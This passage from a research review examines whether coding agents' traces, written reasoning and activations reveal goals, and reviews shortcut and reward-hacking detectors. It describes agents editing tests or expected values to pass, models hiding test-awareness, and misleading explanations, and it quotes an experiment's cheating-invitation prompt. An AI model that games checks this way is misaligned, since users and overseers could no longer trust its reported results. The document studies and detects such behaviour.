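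Two agents with equal solve rates may have solved different tasks, which could explain some of the differences in their steps. Three case studies avoid this problem because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved the task in all five attempts. On one of these tasks, Opus averaged 62.4 actions and 12.4 test runs, while Sol averaged 15.0 actions and 3.4 test runs. On the other two, Opus took about 6 and 3.5 times as many actions as Sol.

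Configurations could also usually be recognised by how they worked. Badertdinov and Golubev divided 413 Python projects into two halves and, for each half, gave each of 111 configurations a profile of eight numbers, such as how often it switched between types of action. The profiles left out success, the number of actions and the names of tools. The most similar profile in the other half belonged to the same configuration 85.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent by chance.

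Some of this accuracy may come from the tasks, because the configurations had not all attempted the same mix of them. A second comparison reduces this problem by using sixteen configurations that attempted the same 111 tasks in five programming languages. Profiles from some of the languages identified the configuration in the others 90.3 per cent of the time, against 6.25 per cent by chance. Accuracy fell to 56.3 per cent for the hardest split of the languages. Badertdinov and Golubev did not read the agents' written reasoning, and they present the profiles as low-level signatures, not as evidence about strategy.

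User-controlled settings also changed the steps agents took. Many models have an effort setting that governs how much they reason. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised it from low to extra high for Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code scaffold, the average number of actions rose from 31.3 to 54.4. More than half of the added actions were exploring and reading, and the number of test runs hardly changed. The share of runs in which the agent looked over its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7 to 66.8 per cent, so this final check may reflect the user's choice of setting rather than the agent's care.

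### Clues to difficulty

Shu and colleagues ran five combinations of model and scaffold on 500 tasks and examined the resulting 2,500 traces for patterns that might explain failure. The most consistent pattern was the search loop, which they define as at least ten searches or file reads in a row without an edit or a test. It appeared in 41.1 per cent of successful runs and 56.1 per cent of failed ones. It also appeared in 34.2 per cent of runs on easy tasks and 67.6 per cent of runs on hard ones, so a difficult task may cause both the long search and the failure.

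Either candidate goal could lead an agent to read more when a bug is hard to find, and an agent that is simply lost will read more too.

Skipped checks are an even less dependable sign. Shu and colleagues recorded whether an agent ran a test after its last edit to the program and within its last five actions. Such a test was missing from 63.2 per cent of successful runs and 58.2 per cent of failed ones. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, it was missing more often from failed runs. An agent may reasonably skip a check when it is almost certain of its repair, so a missing test doesn't show that the agent is indifferent to the result.

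Gao and colleagues compared 16 successful and 16 failed runs of an agent called SWE-agent. Over whole traces, the two groups had about the same share of passages labelled as reflection. In the last three turns, reflection made up 9.5 per cent of the labels in failed runs and 2.8 per cent in successful ones. They also describe a run on Django in which the agent wrote that it would be prudent to test its change, noted that it could not run a Django server, and submitted the change anyway. This pattern occurred in four of the failed runs and one of the successful ones. If five such runs were distributed at random among the 32, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three. Even an agent that wanted working code might have submitted its best attempt if it could not test it.

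### Does what a run reveals reach the code?

If an agent makes diagnostic runs to get information, some of that information should turn up in its later edits. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, looked for this in 29,260 traces from his own use of coding agents, recorded between February and October 2026. The agents wrote 1.36 million lines of code, of which 25.8 per cent belonged to small programs that they ran once and never saved.

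Monperrus then examined 24,957 edits that Claude Code agents made to saved files. An edit counted as learned from a run if it contained a distinctive number or name that first appeared in the session in a program's output. Of the edits, 11.6 per cent met this test. When Monperrus matched each session with the output of an unrelated one, the figure was 0.12 per cent, so chance explains very little of the result.

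The true share is probably higher, because an agent can act on an output without copying anything from it. In the `total` example, the script prints `[2, 5]` and the agent then writes `items = values`. The output led to the repair, but they share no distinctive text, so Monperrus's method would miss the connection.

The same method would count some cheating as learning. Suppose the function returned 107 when the test expected 112. An agent could make the faulty function pass by changing the expected value to 107, a number it had first seen in a program's output. Monperrus found that 19.1 per cent of edits to test files contained something learned from a run, compared with 9.5 per cent of edits to other code. He takes this as a sign that agents write tests to check what they have observed. That is often good practice, but the 19.1 per cent could also include edits like the one above.

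These figures show that information from diagnostic runs ends up in code, but they don't show what the agent wanted it for. They come from one researcher's projects, mostly in Python, and the agents had standing instructions to write tests and check results by running code.

### How well people read a trace

Reading a single trace closely may not reveal what the counts miss. Hutter and Pradel gave twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which an agent was supposed to add income tracking to a finance program but got stuck repeating the same edit. Half used the raw logs, and half used AgentStepper, a tool that summarises each event and shows how the code changed. The median scores were 64 per cent with the logs and 67 per cent with AgentStepper.

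Only some of the questions concerned the agent's goals, and others were about details such as which packages it had installed, so the scores do not measure how well people recognise goals. The researchers also marked the answers against their own reading of the trace. Still, people who miss about a third of the marks on mostly factual questions have a weak basis for judging what the agent was trying to do.

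The participants also looked for faults in two scaffolds. In one, a tool reported that it had changed the code when it had not. Participants found the fault in 2 of 12 attempts with the raw logs and in 6 of 10 with AgentStepper. Someone who misses such a fault sees the agent keep testing a repair that was never applied, and may think the model is careless.

### Does the goal belong to the model or to the whole system?

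Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0 per cent of its edits with a built-in editing tool in a generic scaffold and 92.4 per cent in Claude Code. Such a change might raise doubt about whether the goal belongs to the model, since the scaffold affects the steps. But the difference is little evidence about goals, because a person who switches to another text editor still wants to write the same letter.

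Shu and colleagues compared runs of the same model in two scaffolds and checked whether the agent had searched, read or edited different parts of the project. With GPT-5.4, the runs diverged noticeably in 93.0 per cent of comparisons between Codex and OpenCode, another coding scaffold. With Claude Opus 4.6, they diverged in only 18.6 per cent of comparisons between Claude Code and OpenCode. The scaffold's effect therefore seems to depend on the model, although the two comparisons used different pairs of scaffolds.

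There is a good case for ascribing the goal to the whole system. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study an agent together with its environment, because behaviour comes from the interaction between them. Zhuo and Liu study the assembled agent partly because that is what developers ship. Persistence that comes from the scaffold also supports this view. If a scaffold sends the model back to work until the test passes, the whole system pursues a passing test even when the model alone would have stopped after one attempt.

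The model also matters a good deal. When Badertdinov and Golubev limited their search to 107 configurations that shared one generic scaffold, they identified the right one 85.5 per cent of the time. The differences that set these configurations apart must come mainly from the models and their settings.

An experimenter can find out whether a tendency belongs to the model, the scaffold, or the combination by running the same model in several scaffolds on a separating case, such as a bug that takes a lot of work to fix when the test is easy to edit. If the agent edits the test in every scaffold, the tendency belongs to the model, and a developer would have to retrain or replace the model to remove it. If the agent edits the test only in the scaffold that requires a passing test, changing the scaffold may be enough. If the tendency requires both a certain model and a certain scaffold, it belongs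 to the combination, and there is no further fact about which of them "really" has the goal.

### Habit, purpose and the limits of watching

A style that stays the same from project to project may be a habit, which doesn't reveal what the agent's goals are. Some regularities in agents' traces are of this kind. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 used the option that shortens test output in 22.7 per cent of its test runs and Opus 5 used it in 99.8 per cent, but this difference is no reason to infer that Opus 5 has a new goal.

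Plasticity means that a single system changes its route when conditions change. The 60 matched pairs therefore do not support the reply that different routes to the same result are what plasticity predicts. If two commuters always take their own roads to the same office, neither has shown that they could find another way when a road is closed.

The relevant evidence is how a single configuration's behaviour varies from task to task, and the collections offer only hints about this. In the three case studies, Opus 5 averaged 12.4, 6.6 and 9.2 test runs, while Sol's averages stayed between 3.4 and 4.6. Opus may have been adjusting its checks to the task, or some projects may have prompted more of its usual routine. The overall profiles cannot distinguish these explanations because they average over many tasks. An agent could have a recognisable average profile and still choose each check for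 good reasons.

More traces of the same kind would not settle whether the agent is goal-directed. On ordinary tasks, a well-trained habit and a real goal can produce much the same steps. When they do, by Orseau and colleagues' calculation, 143,209 such traces would not change the odds between the two explanations. In a large collection, the task, its difficulty, the scaffold and the instructions also vary together, so it is hard to tell which of them the agent was responding to. Cherep and colleagues therefore want researchers to change the environment as well as observe behaviour, and Shu and colleagues also call for intervention studies.

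*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes one such intervention. Models with similar solve rates differed sharply in how often they wrote their own test files, so the experimenters prompted two models to write at least one new test file and the other two to write none. The prompt had the intended effect in 1,363 cases, and in 84.2 per cent of these the agent succeeded or failed just as it had before. None of the four models showed a statistically significant change in solve rate.

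Writing tests may have been a habit that made little difference. But the agents had used their test files more to print values than to check them against expected results. An agent that could no longer write test files may have got the same information with a one-line command, as a goal-directed agent should. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to look at what the agents did instead of writing tests. If they made more diagnostic runs, mainly on bugs they could not find by reading the code, habit would be the weaker explanation.

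## Evidence from written reasoning and internal activations

A habit and a goal can produce the same debugging steps, but the processes inside the model that produce them should differ. The mechanistic criterion relies on this difference, since it requires an internal state that represents the goal and helps cause the agent's actions.

### A machine that looks up every reply

The best-known argument for looking inside a system is a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers list every sensible conversation two people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because English has finitely many words. A simple machine stores it. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second line. After the person replies, it finds the conversations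 that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth line of one of them.

Block's machine can answer sensibly whatever anyone types, but he thinks it has no more intelligence than a toaster, because a programmer thought of all its replies in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced, and not only on what a system does or would do.

The argument about intelligence also applies to goals. The machine in Section 3 that stores a keen debugger's answer to every situation would pass every test in Section 2 because its programmers would have written a suitable entry for each case, but any goals behind those entries would belong to the programmers.

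One objection is that this argument would also rule out machines that might really be intelligent, since programmers design those too. Block replies that a machine with its own means of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as people do even though their parents helped to produce it. The lookup machine is more like a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block also doesn't require intelligent beings to work as humans do. If Martians behaved like us but processed information differently, denying that they were intelligent would be chauvinism.

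Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On this view, wanting `total` to be correct is a state that results from the user's request, combines with beliefs about the code to produce diagnostic runs and repairs, and ends when the function works. Block describes a similar puzzle about a body that a crowd of tiny people operates from inside to imitate a person. Some functionalists reply that if my best friend turned out to be such a body, I should still consider him intelligent, because inner differences that never affect behaviour are irrelevant. Block offers the lookup machine as a reason to reject this reply.

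Functionalists can give a better reply by agreeing that the lookup machine wants nothing. In the simplest version of their theory, as Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism*, a mental state is a state of an abstract machine, defined by a table of rules that relates it to the machine's inputs, outputs and other states. The lookup machine has only a record of the conversation and a list to search, so nothing in it plays the role of a desire that combines with many different beliefs. This reply gives up the claim that behaviour is enough, but keeps the claim that it doesn't matter what a system is made of. The resulting view is close to the mechanistic criterion.

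Real models could contain small pieces of such a lookup machine. A model that saw a public bug and its repair during training might reproduce the whole debugging sequence from memory. Block's argument gives a reason to care whether it did, but is less useful for deciding what else to look for. It rules out one kind of inner process without specifying which kinds are good enough, since Block says only that the lookup machine lacks a certain richness.

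### Information that is present and information that is used

Researchers usually study a model's internal activations with an activation classifier. They run the model on many inputs, record its activations, and train a small second model, the classifier, to predict some property from them, such as whether a test is wrong. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about that property.

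The model may still not use the information. After an agent reads `total`, for example, a classifier could probably recover the number of lines in the function from the agent's activations, though that number is irrelevant to the repair. A powerful classifier might also make inferences that the model did not. If the activations recorded only the text of the function, the classifier could still learn that `set` discards repeated values.

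Researchers therefore also need to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, activation patching, which replaces the activations in one part of the network with those from an input that differs in a single respect. Just before step 7 of the `total` trace, an experimenter could insert activations from a run in which the list had no repeated numbers. If the agent then no longer examined the list, the original activations had helped to cause the diagnostic run.

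### What written reasoning can predict

Written reasoning is easier to examine than activations because anyone can read it. In step 4, the agent writes that the loop probably stops one item too soon, and it then edits the code to lengthen the loop. A reader could have predicted the edit from that sentence, but this shows only that the two are consistent. The sentence was already in the prompt when the model produced the edit, and language models tend to continue a text consistently. We still don't know whether the agent's suspicion had anything to do with the evidence from step 3.

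A harder test is whether the sentence predicts what the agent would do in a slightly different case, such as when the print statement shows three lines. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations in this way, though on simpler decisions than debugging. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted how the first would answer about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

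NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If the predicting model is right 60 per cent of the time without explanations and 70 per cent with them, the NSG is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 25 per cent. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, and averaged the results from five predicting models. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with scores from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The result also held when the predicting models saw the written reasoning instead of the explanation meant for the user.

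An explanation could help without revealing anything about the model that wrote it, simply by pointing out what matters in a medical case. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer:

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
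| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, the models' own explanations were better than an outsider's, so they contain something that an outsider's explanation lacks. But the outsider's explanation achieved about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit came from a sensible account of the case that any competent model could have written. Likewise, "I suspect an off-by-one error" may help a reader mainly because many programmers would suspect the same on seeing two lines instead of three.

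Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models guessed wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving it into four women. It chose to keep the car going straight, citing a principle against taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The debugging equivalent would be an agent that leaves a test alone "because tests define the requirements" and then edits a similar test in the next project.

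Explanations were least useful for such moral dilemmas (an average score of 6.0 per cent) and most useful for diagnosing diabetes (42.8 per cent). All the questions had two possible answers, whereas a coding agent chooses among many possible edits. Mayne and colleagues also note that the models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. An agent that has just changed a test to make it pass may have one.

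Other researchers have tested more directly whether a model's stated reasons match the causes of its answers. In a common design, used by several groups in 2025, researchers add a hint to the question, confirm that it changes the model's answer, and check whether the model mentions it. A model that follows the hint but gives some other reason has left out a cause. Mayne and colleagues object that such hints seldom change newer models' answers, so these tests now yield little evidence either way. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises another common design, in which researchers delete the words that an explanation names and see whether the answer changes. It argues that such methods do not suit explanations that models write about themselves. It also reports that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse. When this happens, the request has changed the process being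 studied.

The most direct test for debugging is to edit the agent's written hypothesis. An experimenter can stop the agent after it writes about the loop, replace the sentence with "the list is probably too short before the loop begins", and let it continue. If the agent then examines the list, the sentence influences what it does. If it lengthens the loop anyway, something other than the sentence caused that change. Even the first result would not explain why the model wrote the original sentence.

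Written reasoning is also becoming less complete. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects recent statements from the leading developers. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially less informative to a monitor than earlier models' reasoning, and that Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning remained legible and informative. Mayne and colleagues' results come from earlier models and may not hold for these newer ones.

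Some models can backtrack without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a model that reasons in its activations and tracks which answer to a multiple-choice question is ahead at each internal step. In 32 per cent of cases, one answer led for at least three steps, then another led for at least three and became the final answer. In 72 per cent of these reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option worded most like the question. This looks like rejecting a superficial match, though only 52 per cent of reversals ended at the correct answer. An agent that goes directly to the right line may therefore have considered and rejected other lines without its trace showing it.

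### A map inside the model

Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with activation classifiers in the most complete study of this kind. Their agent used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, and moved through grids one square at a time. The prompt contained the whole grid as text and an instruction to reach a square marked G in as few steps as possible. The researchers varied the grid's width from 7 to 15 squares and its walls from none to a full maze.

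The agent chose worse moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated, reflected or transposed a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. A memorised set of moves would probably have failed some of these tests, so the agent was responding to the layout.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent took the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

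The agent fetched the key when it needed it, as a goal-directed agent should, but sometimes also when it did not. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. This kind of mixed behavior makes debugging traces hard to interpret, because a single run with the door would have looked entirely purposeful.

The researchers recorded activations just before the model began to reason and trained classifiers to predict from them what each square contained. A linear classifier was right for at most 39.1 per cent of squares. A small neural network, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, reached about 70 per cent. It usually marked the right squares for the agent and the goal, but it also marked neighbouring squares. Its single best prediction for each was less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids.

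An inaccurate internal map of the grid could explain some of the agent's mistakes. If the agent believes the goal is one square further left than it is, a move may be wrong on the real grid but right given that belief. Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on the decoded map and found that, on average, 57.9 per cent of the wrong moves were right on that map. They conclude that many failures came from the map's inaccuracy rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

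Some of that 57.9 per cent is probably due to chance. In an open grid, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so even a map with the goal in the wrong place would make many wrong moves look right. In a maze, usually only one move is right, and there the share fell to 37.4 per cent, compared with 88.4 per cent in grids with few walls. Applying maps from unrelated runs would show how much is due to chance. The agent's moves also matched the decoded map slightly less often than the real grid, on average 82.5 per cent of the time against 86.9 per cent. When the researchers allowed up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal, the maps accounted for more moves, but with that many positions, almost any move is right for at least one of them.

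A second classifier predicted the agent's next ten moves together from its activations. The classifier got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. Longer plans were harder to recover. Before reasoning, the classifier got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. Larger classifiers did not do consistently better, which suggests that the classifiers were reading the moves from the activations rather than solving the maze themselves.

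After reasoning, the next move was easier to decode from the model's activations, but the map was harder to decode. On the grids where Arghal and colleagues compared the two, accuracy for the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent. They interpret this as a shift from representing the grid's layout to choosing a move. The rise in next-move accuracy is less informative than it looks, because by then the model has usually settled on a move in its written reasoning and is about to output it. The early traces of a five-move plan are better evidence that the model looks ahead.

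Finally, the researchers tested whether the model used the information the classifiers had decoded. They replaced some of its activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and a different move was best. Replacing activations in any one of three layers (successive stages of the network's computation) changed the move in none of 456 runs. Replacing them in all the layers together did change it, but only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing every activation for the text of the grid, however, is almost the same as giving the model a different grid. The result confirms that the agent's moves depend on the layout, as the behavioural tests had already suggested, but does not show that the decoded map guides them. Arghal and colleagues accept that they have not established this causal link.

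A model can also represent where something is without having the goal of reaching it. A model instructed to avoid the square marked G would still need to represent its position, and the same classifier could probably detect it. To distinguish the goal from the location, an experimenter could change only the instruction and look for activations that change with it. In the `total` example, detecting that the test expects 12 doesn't distinguish between the two candidate goals, because both require that information. A more useful classifier would detect whether the agent is treating 12 as a fact about the function or as an obstacle to passing the test.

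In debugging, the agent also cannot see what it is looking for. Arghal and colleagues tried a version of their task in which the agent could not see distant squares. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards known dead ends, and it almost never mentioned its past moves in its reasoning. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model at the time, also backtracked needlessly. The researchers set this version aside because they could not tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness. Their positive results therefore come from a task in which the agent does not need to gather information.

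### Backtracking on demand

Backtracking is one of the most suggestive debugging steps, since it seems to show an agent responding to evidence that it was wrong. Researchers have found that they can make a model backtrack by changing its activations. Venhoff and colleagues worked with smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They had GPT-4o mark each sentence in which a model abandoned an approach, averaged the activations just before and during these sentences, and subtracted the average over all the reasoning:

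backtracking direction = mean activation around backtracking − mean activation overall

They then added this difference to the activations while the models worked on 50 new problems. This made the models backtrack more often, and subtracting the difference made them backtrack less. Similar directions controlled how often the models expressed uncertainty or made up examples to test an idea.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, traced the backtracking direction to an earlier stage of training. They compared one of these reasoning models with Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary model from which DeepSeek had made it. The two models read the same reasoning and produced similar backtracking directions. Either direction made the reasoning model backtrack, but neither had this effect on the ordinary model. Ward and colleagues infer that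 training in reasoning connected something already present in the ordinary model to a new behaviour.

The direction worked best when Ward and colleagues calculated it from text about 8 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model changed course. It did not work by directly raising the probability of the word "Wait". These findings suggest that the direction is related to the decision to backtrack and not just to the words that usually accompany it. But they mainly measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", and adding random noise to the activations also made these words more frequent, though less so than the direction did.

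A step can still be evidence of a goal even if someone can trigger it from outside. A surgeon can make a person's arm move by stimulating the brain, but people still move their arms for reasons. Whether the step is evidence of a goal depends on what normally triggers it. If the activations move in the backtracking direction when a test result contradicts the agent's hypothesis, but not when it confirms the hypothesis, they are part of a process that responds to evidence. The backtracking is a habit if they move that way every few sentences regardless of what has happened.

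An experimenter could try to find out by running the `total` trace up to step 5 and giving the agent either a failing or a passing result. The direction that Ward and colleagues found is not yet reliable enough for this test, because it was present throughout the reasoning, including many places where the model did not backtrack, and was sometimes absent where it did. They suspect that it is one of several triggers for backtracking. They also studied changes of mind in written reasoning, whereas the agent restores a line in a file in step 6, which may have a different cause.

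These experiments weaken any inference from a single reversal, because they show that a model can write "Wait, that can't be right" when it has found nothing wrong. Developers can also train the form of backtracking directly. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) fine-tunes a model on ordinary good solutions and on partly correct ones that teach it when to go back a step. Such a model may backtrack because going back usually works, or because it is imitating its training examples. As with the rats, the difference between these explanations should appear when going back stops being useful.

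### Can a classifier recognise goal-directedness itself?

The studies so far look for particular contents, such as a map or a plan. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness in general. They begin with policies, which are rules that give an action for every situation. One can produce a policy by choosing actions at random, or by choosing a reward at random and working out how to earn nearly as much of it as possible. The goal-directedness of a policy is then the ratio of two probabilities:

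G = P(policy | chosen to earn a reward) ÷ P(policy | chosen at random)

If both methods are equally common and a classifier gives a policy an 80 per cent chance of coming from the first, G is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. A stricter version compares policies for sparse rewards, which only a few situations provide, with policies for rewards that are available almost everywhere. An agent that seeks a sparse reward usually has to look several steps ahead.

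In small artificial worlds with ten situations and four actions, the most useful clue that a policy had been optimized for a reward was that it less often chose actions that left it where it was. Xu and Rivera then moved to LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on every token of the solutions to school mathematics problems and others on one random token per solution, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups' activations apart. On models trained with a different set of problems, the classifier still ranked those trained on one token as the most sparse, followed by those trained on ten tokens and then those trained on every token.

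The classifier detects something consistent, but it is doubtful that this is goal-directedness. In the artificial worlds, a sparse reward makes planning ahead worthwhile. A random token in the middle of a solution does not, because the model still only has to predict the next token, with fewer examples to learn from. The classifier may instead be detecting how much each copy had learned. Xu and Rivera present the language-model experiment as an analogy to their definition and describe the results as preliminary.

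Rajcic and Søgaard, who also doubt behavioural measures, object to the whole approach, partly because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, and even a single system may have several. A classifier that learns what goal-directedness looks like in one model may therefore miss it in another, a possibility Block's Martians also illustrate. Researchers shouldn't expect a universal detector, then, but they can train a separate classifier for each model. Several mechanisms within one model are a harder problem, which Ward and colleagues may have encountered with backtracking.

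They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. A mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese. A coding agent might likewise represent only "remove the error message". In a project with good tests, this would still lead it to write correct functions, but a classifier trained to detect "make the function correct" would find nothing. The narrower representation is the important one to find for predicting what the agent will do in a project with bad tests.

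Rajcic and Søgaard add that an agent may not need to represent its goal even in this narrow way. They cite research in which the brain activity of mice tracked their progress through a task. Similarly, Arghal and colleagues estimated the distance to the goal from their model's activations, with an average error of about three steps. In a coding agent, a state that represents how close the repair is might serve much the same function as a goal.

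To support their objections, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether classifiers could identify a network's task from its weights, the fixed numbers it acquires in training. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because two networks can compute the same thing with very different weights. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the limitations of their classifiers might explain the failure. Arghal and colleagues instead read activations, which change with each input, and compared them within a single model.

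### Turning activations into sentences

Somebody has to decide in advance what each classifier will look for. A newer method instead describes activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study together. One copy learns to turn an activation into a short text, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the text has to preserve information about it.

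In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these texts indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings with other methods because the training does not directly reward a text for being true or even understandable, so a text could help rebuild an activation and still describe it misleadingly.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards methods that can help with safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving practical, and Anthropic uses such tools as the basis for monitors it runs on deployed models, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Lindsey considers the work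 urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning.

These translations have a weakness as evidence about goals, because the copy that writes them has learned from many accounts of programmers who wanted, suspected and tried things. Given activations from step 3, it might produce "trying to find out why a number is missing" because people usually describe such a step that way. The translation would then repeat the ordinary description of the trace without adding independent evidence for it.

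A translation is more useful when it contains something the trace does not. Suppose the translation before step 8 reads "the expected value is easier to change than the function", while the agent's written reasoning mentions only the repair. The observer then has a candidate goal that may not have been on the list, and an experimenter can test it with a separating case.

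## Experiments on whether traces reveal shortcuts and drifting goals

In the second ending of the `total` example, the agent changes the test's expected value at step 8. A monitor that reads all eight steps and flags the change has detected a divergence from user intent. To predict the divergence, the monitor would have to read only steps 1 to 7 and warn that the agent will probably change the test. Prediction is more useful because someone could still stop the agent, but it is also harder. In this example, it is impossible from the steps alone because the first seven are the same in both endings.

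Most experiments in this area test detection. One that does test prediction is *Goal-Drift Probes*, which used an agent that carries out household tasks in a text-based simulated world. Activation classifiers predicted three steps ahead whether a run would fail, with an AUC of 0.989. AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a score separates two groups:

AUC = P(a failing run scores higher than a successful one) + ½ × P(the two scores tie)

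Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A high step count alone could identify a failing run, so the researchers removed all information that varied linearly with the step number, and the AUC stayed at 0.939 or above. However, the classifiers predicted failure rather than divergence from what the user wanted, and either can happen without the other. The classifiers could also usually identify the agent's task, but this does not show that the agent was pursuing it.

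*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts when reward hacking will become dominant during a model's training. It found that the rate of hacking at the start is not enough to predict this. The forecasts help developers choose how to train a model, but not judge which of its debugging sessions will end in a shortcut.

### Detecting shortcuts in finished code

In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) released 173,561 labelled traces of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempting programming-contest problems. The model had up to three turns per problem and saw test results between turns. In some runs it could rewrite both its solution and the tests, and in others only the solution. Another model, GPT-5.4, labelled most runs by checking the final files for shortcuts, such as a weakened test or a program that prints the expected answers without computing them. The researchers used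 simple rules to label the rest. A human checker, helped by a language model, agreed with 97 per cent of the labels in a sample of 305.

The detector combines the model's activations while it writes code with simple features of the finished files, such as how many test cases are missing. Jiang and colleagues compared only runs on the same problem, so that the detector could not succeed by recognising problems that invite cheating. The mean AUC over 239 problems was 0.997. The file features alone reached 0.985, so a program given only the submitted files can detect shortcuts almost as well. The detector does not measure goal-directedness, because the labels record whether a shortcut is present, not what led to it.

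One comparison by Jiang and colleagues bears on goals because it separates attempting a shortcut from succeeding at it. An agent that deletes a failing test while another test still fails has attempted a shortcut without benefiting from it. Detectors trained only on successful shortcuts were poor at recognising attempts on problems with editable tests, with AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65. Many of them ranked attempted shortcuts as less suspicious than honest work. Finding out what an agent was trying to do therefore also requires examples of failed attempts.

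Jiang and colleagues also applied their detectors to unfinished final turns. The AUCs for a version that reads only activations were:

| Share of the final turn written | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65 |
| 25% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.83 |
| 75% | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0.97 |

The early figures are better than chance, but they may not show prediction. The model may already have written the shortcut by halfway through the turn, and Jiang and colleagues did not record where each shortcut began. The earlier turns were also still in the prompt, so the activations could reflect a shortcut the model had already tried.

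### When nobody suggests the shortcut

In these experiments, Jiang and colleagues used prompts that invited cheating. When the model could edit the tests, they told it that its only goal was to make the tests print "ALL PASS", "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". When the tests were read-only, they added that printing the expected answers counted as success. A model that takes a shortcut under such a prompt may be obeying it, so they define a shortcut relative to the designer's purpose, which was a general solution that passes hidden tests. In effect, they detected when the model took the goal of passing the tests literally.

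They also ran the model without the invitations. With read-only tests, the share of runs with shortcuts fell from about 22 per cent to 0.9 per cent, or 37 of 4,000. When shortcuts are this rare, a detector that caught all 37 but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the honest runs would raise more false alarms than true ones. The detectors did better than that without retraining. The main activation-only version caught 27 of the 37 shortcuts and flagged only about four honest runs. These figures are rough because there were so few shortcuts, but much of the detectors' performance carried over to runs without the invitations.

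When the model could edit the tests, it took shortcuts no less often after Jiang and colleagues removed the words "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY" from the prompt. It took them in 19.5 per cent of runs, compared with 16.3 per cent before, almost always by editing the tests. Shortcuts were therefore rare without those words only when the model could not edit the tests. The shortened prompt still named passing as the only goal and allowed edits to both files, so the 19.5 per cent is not an estimate of how often the model takes shortcuts when a user asks it to fix a bug.

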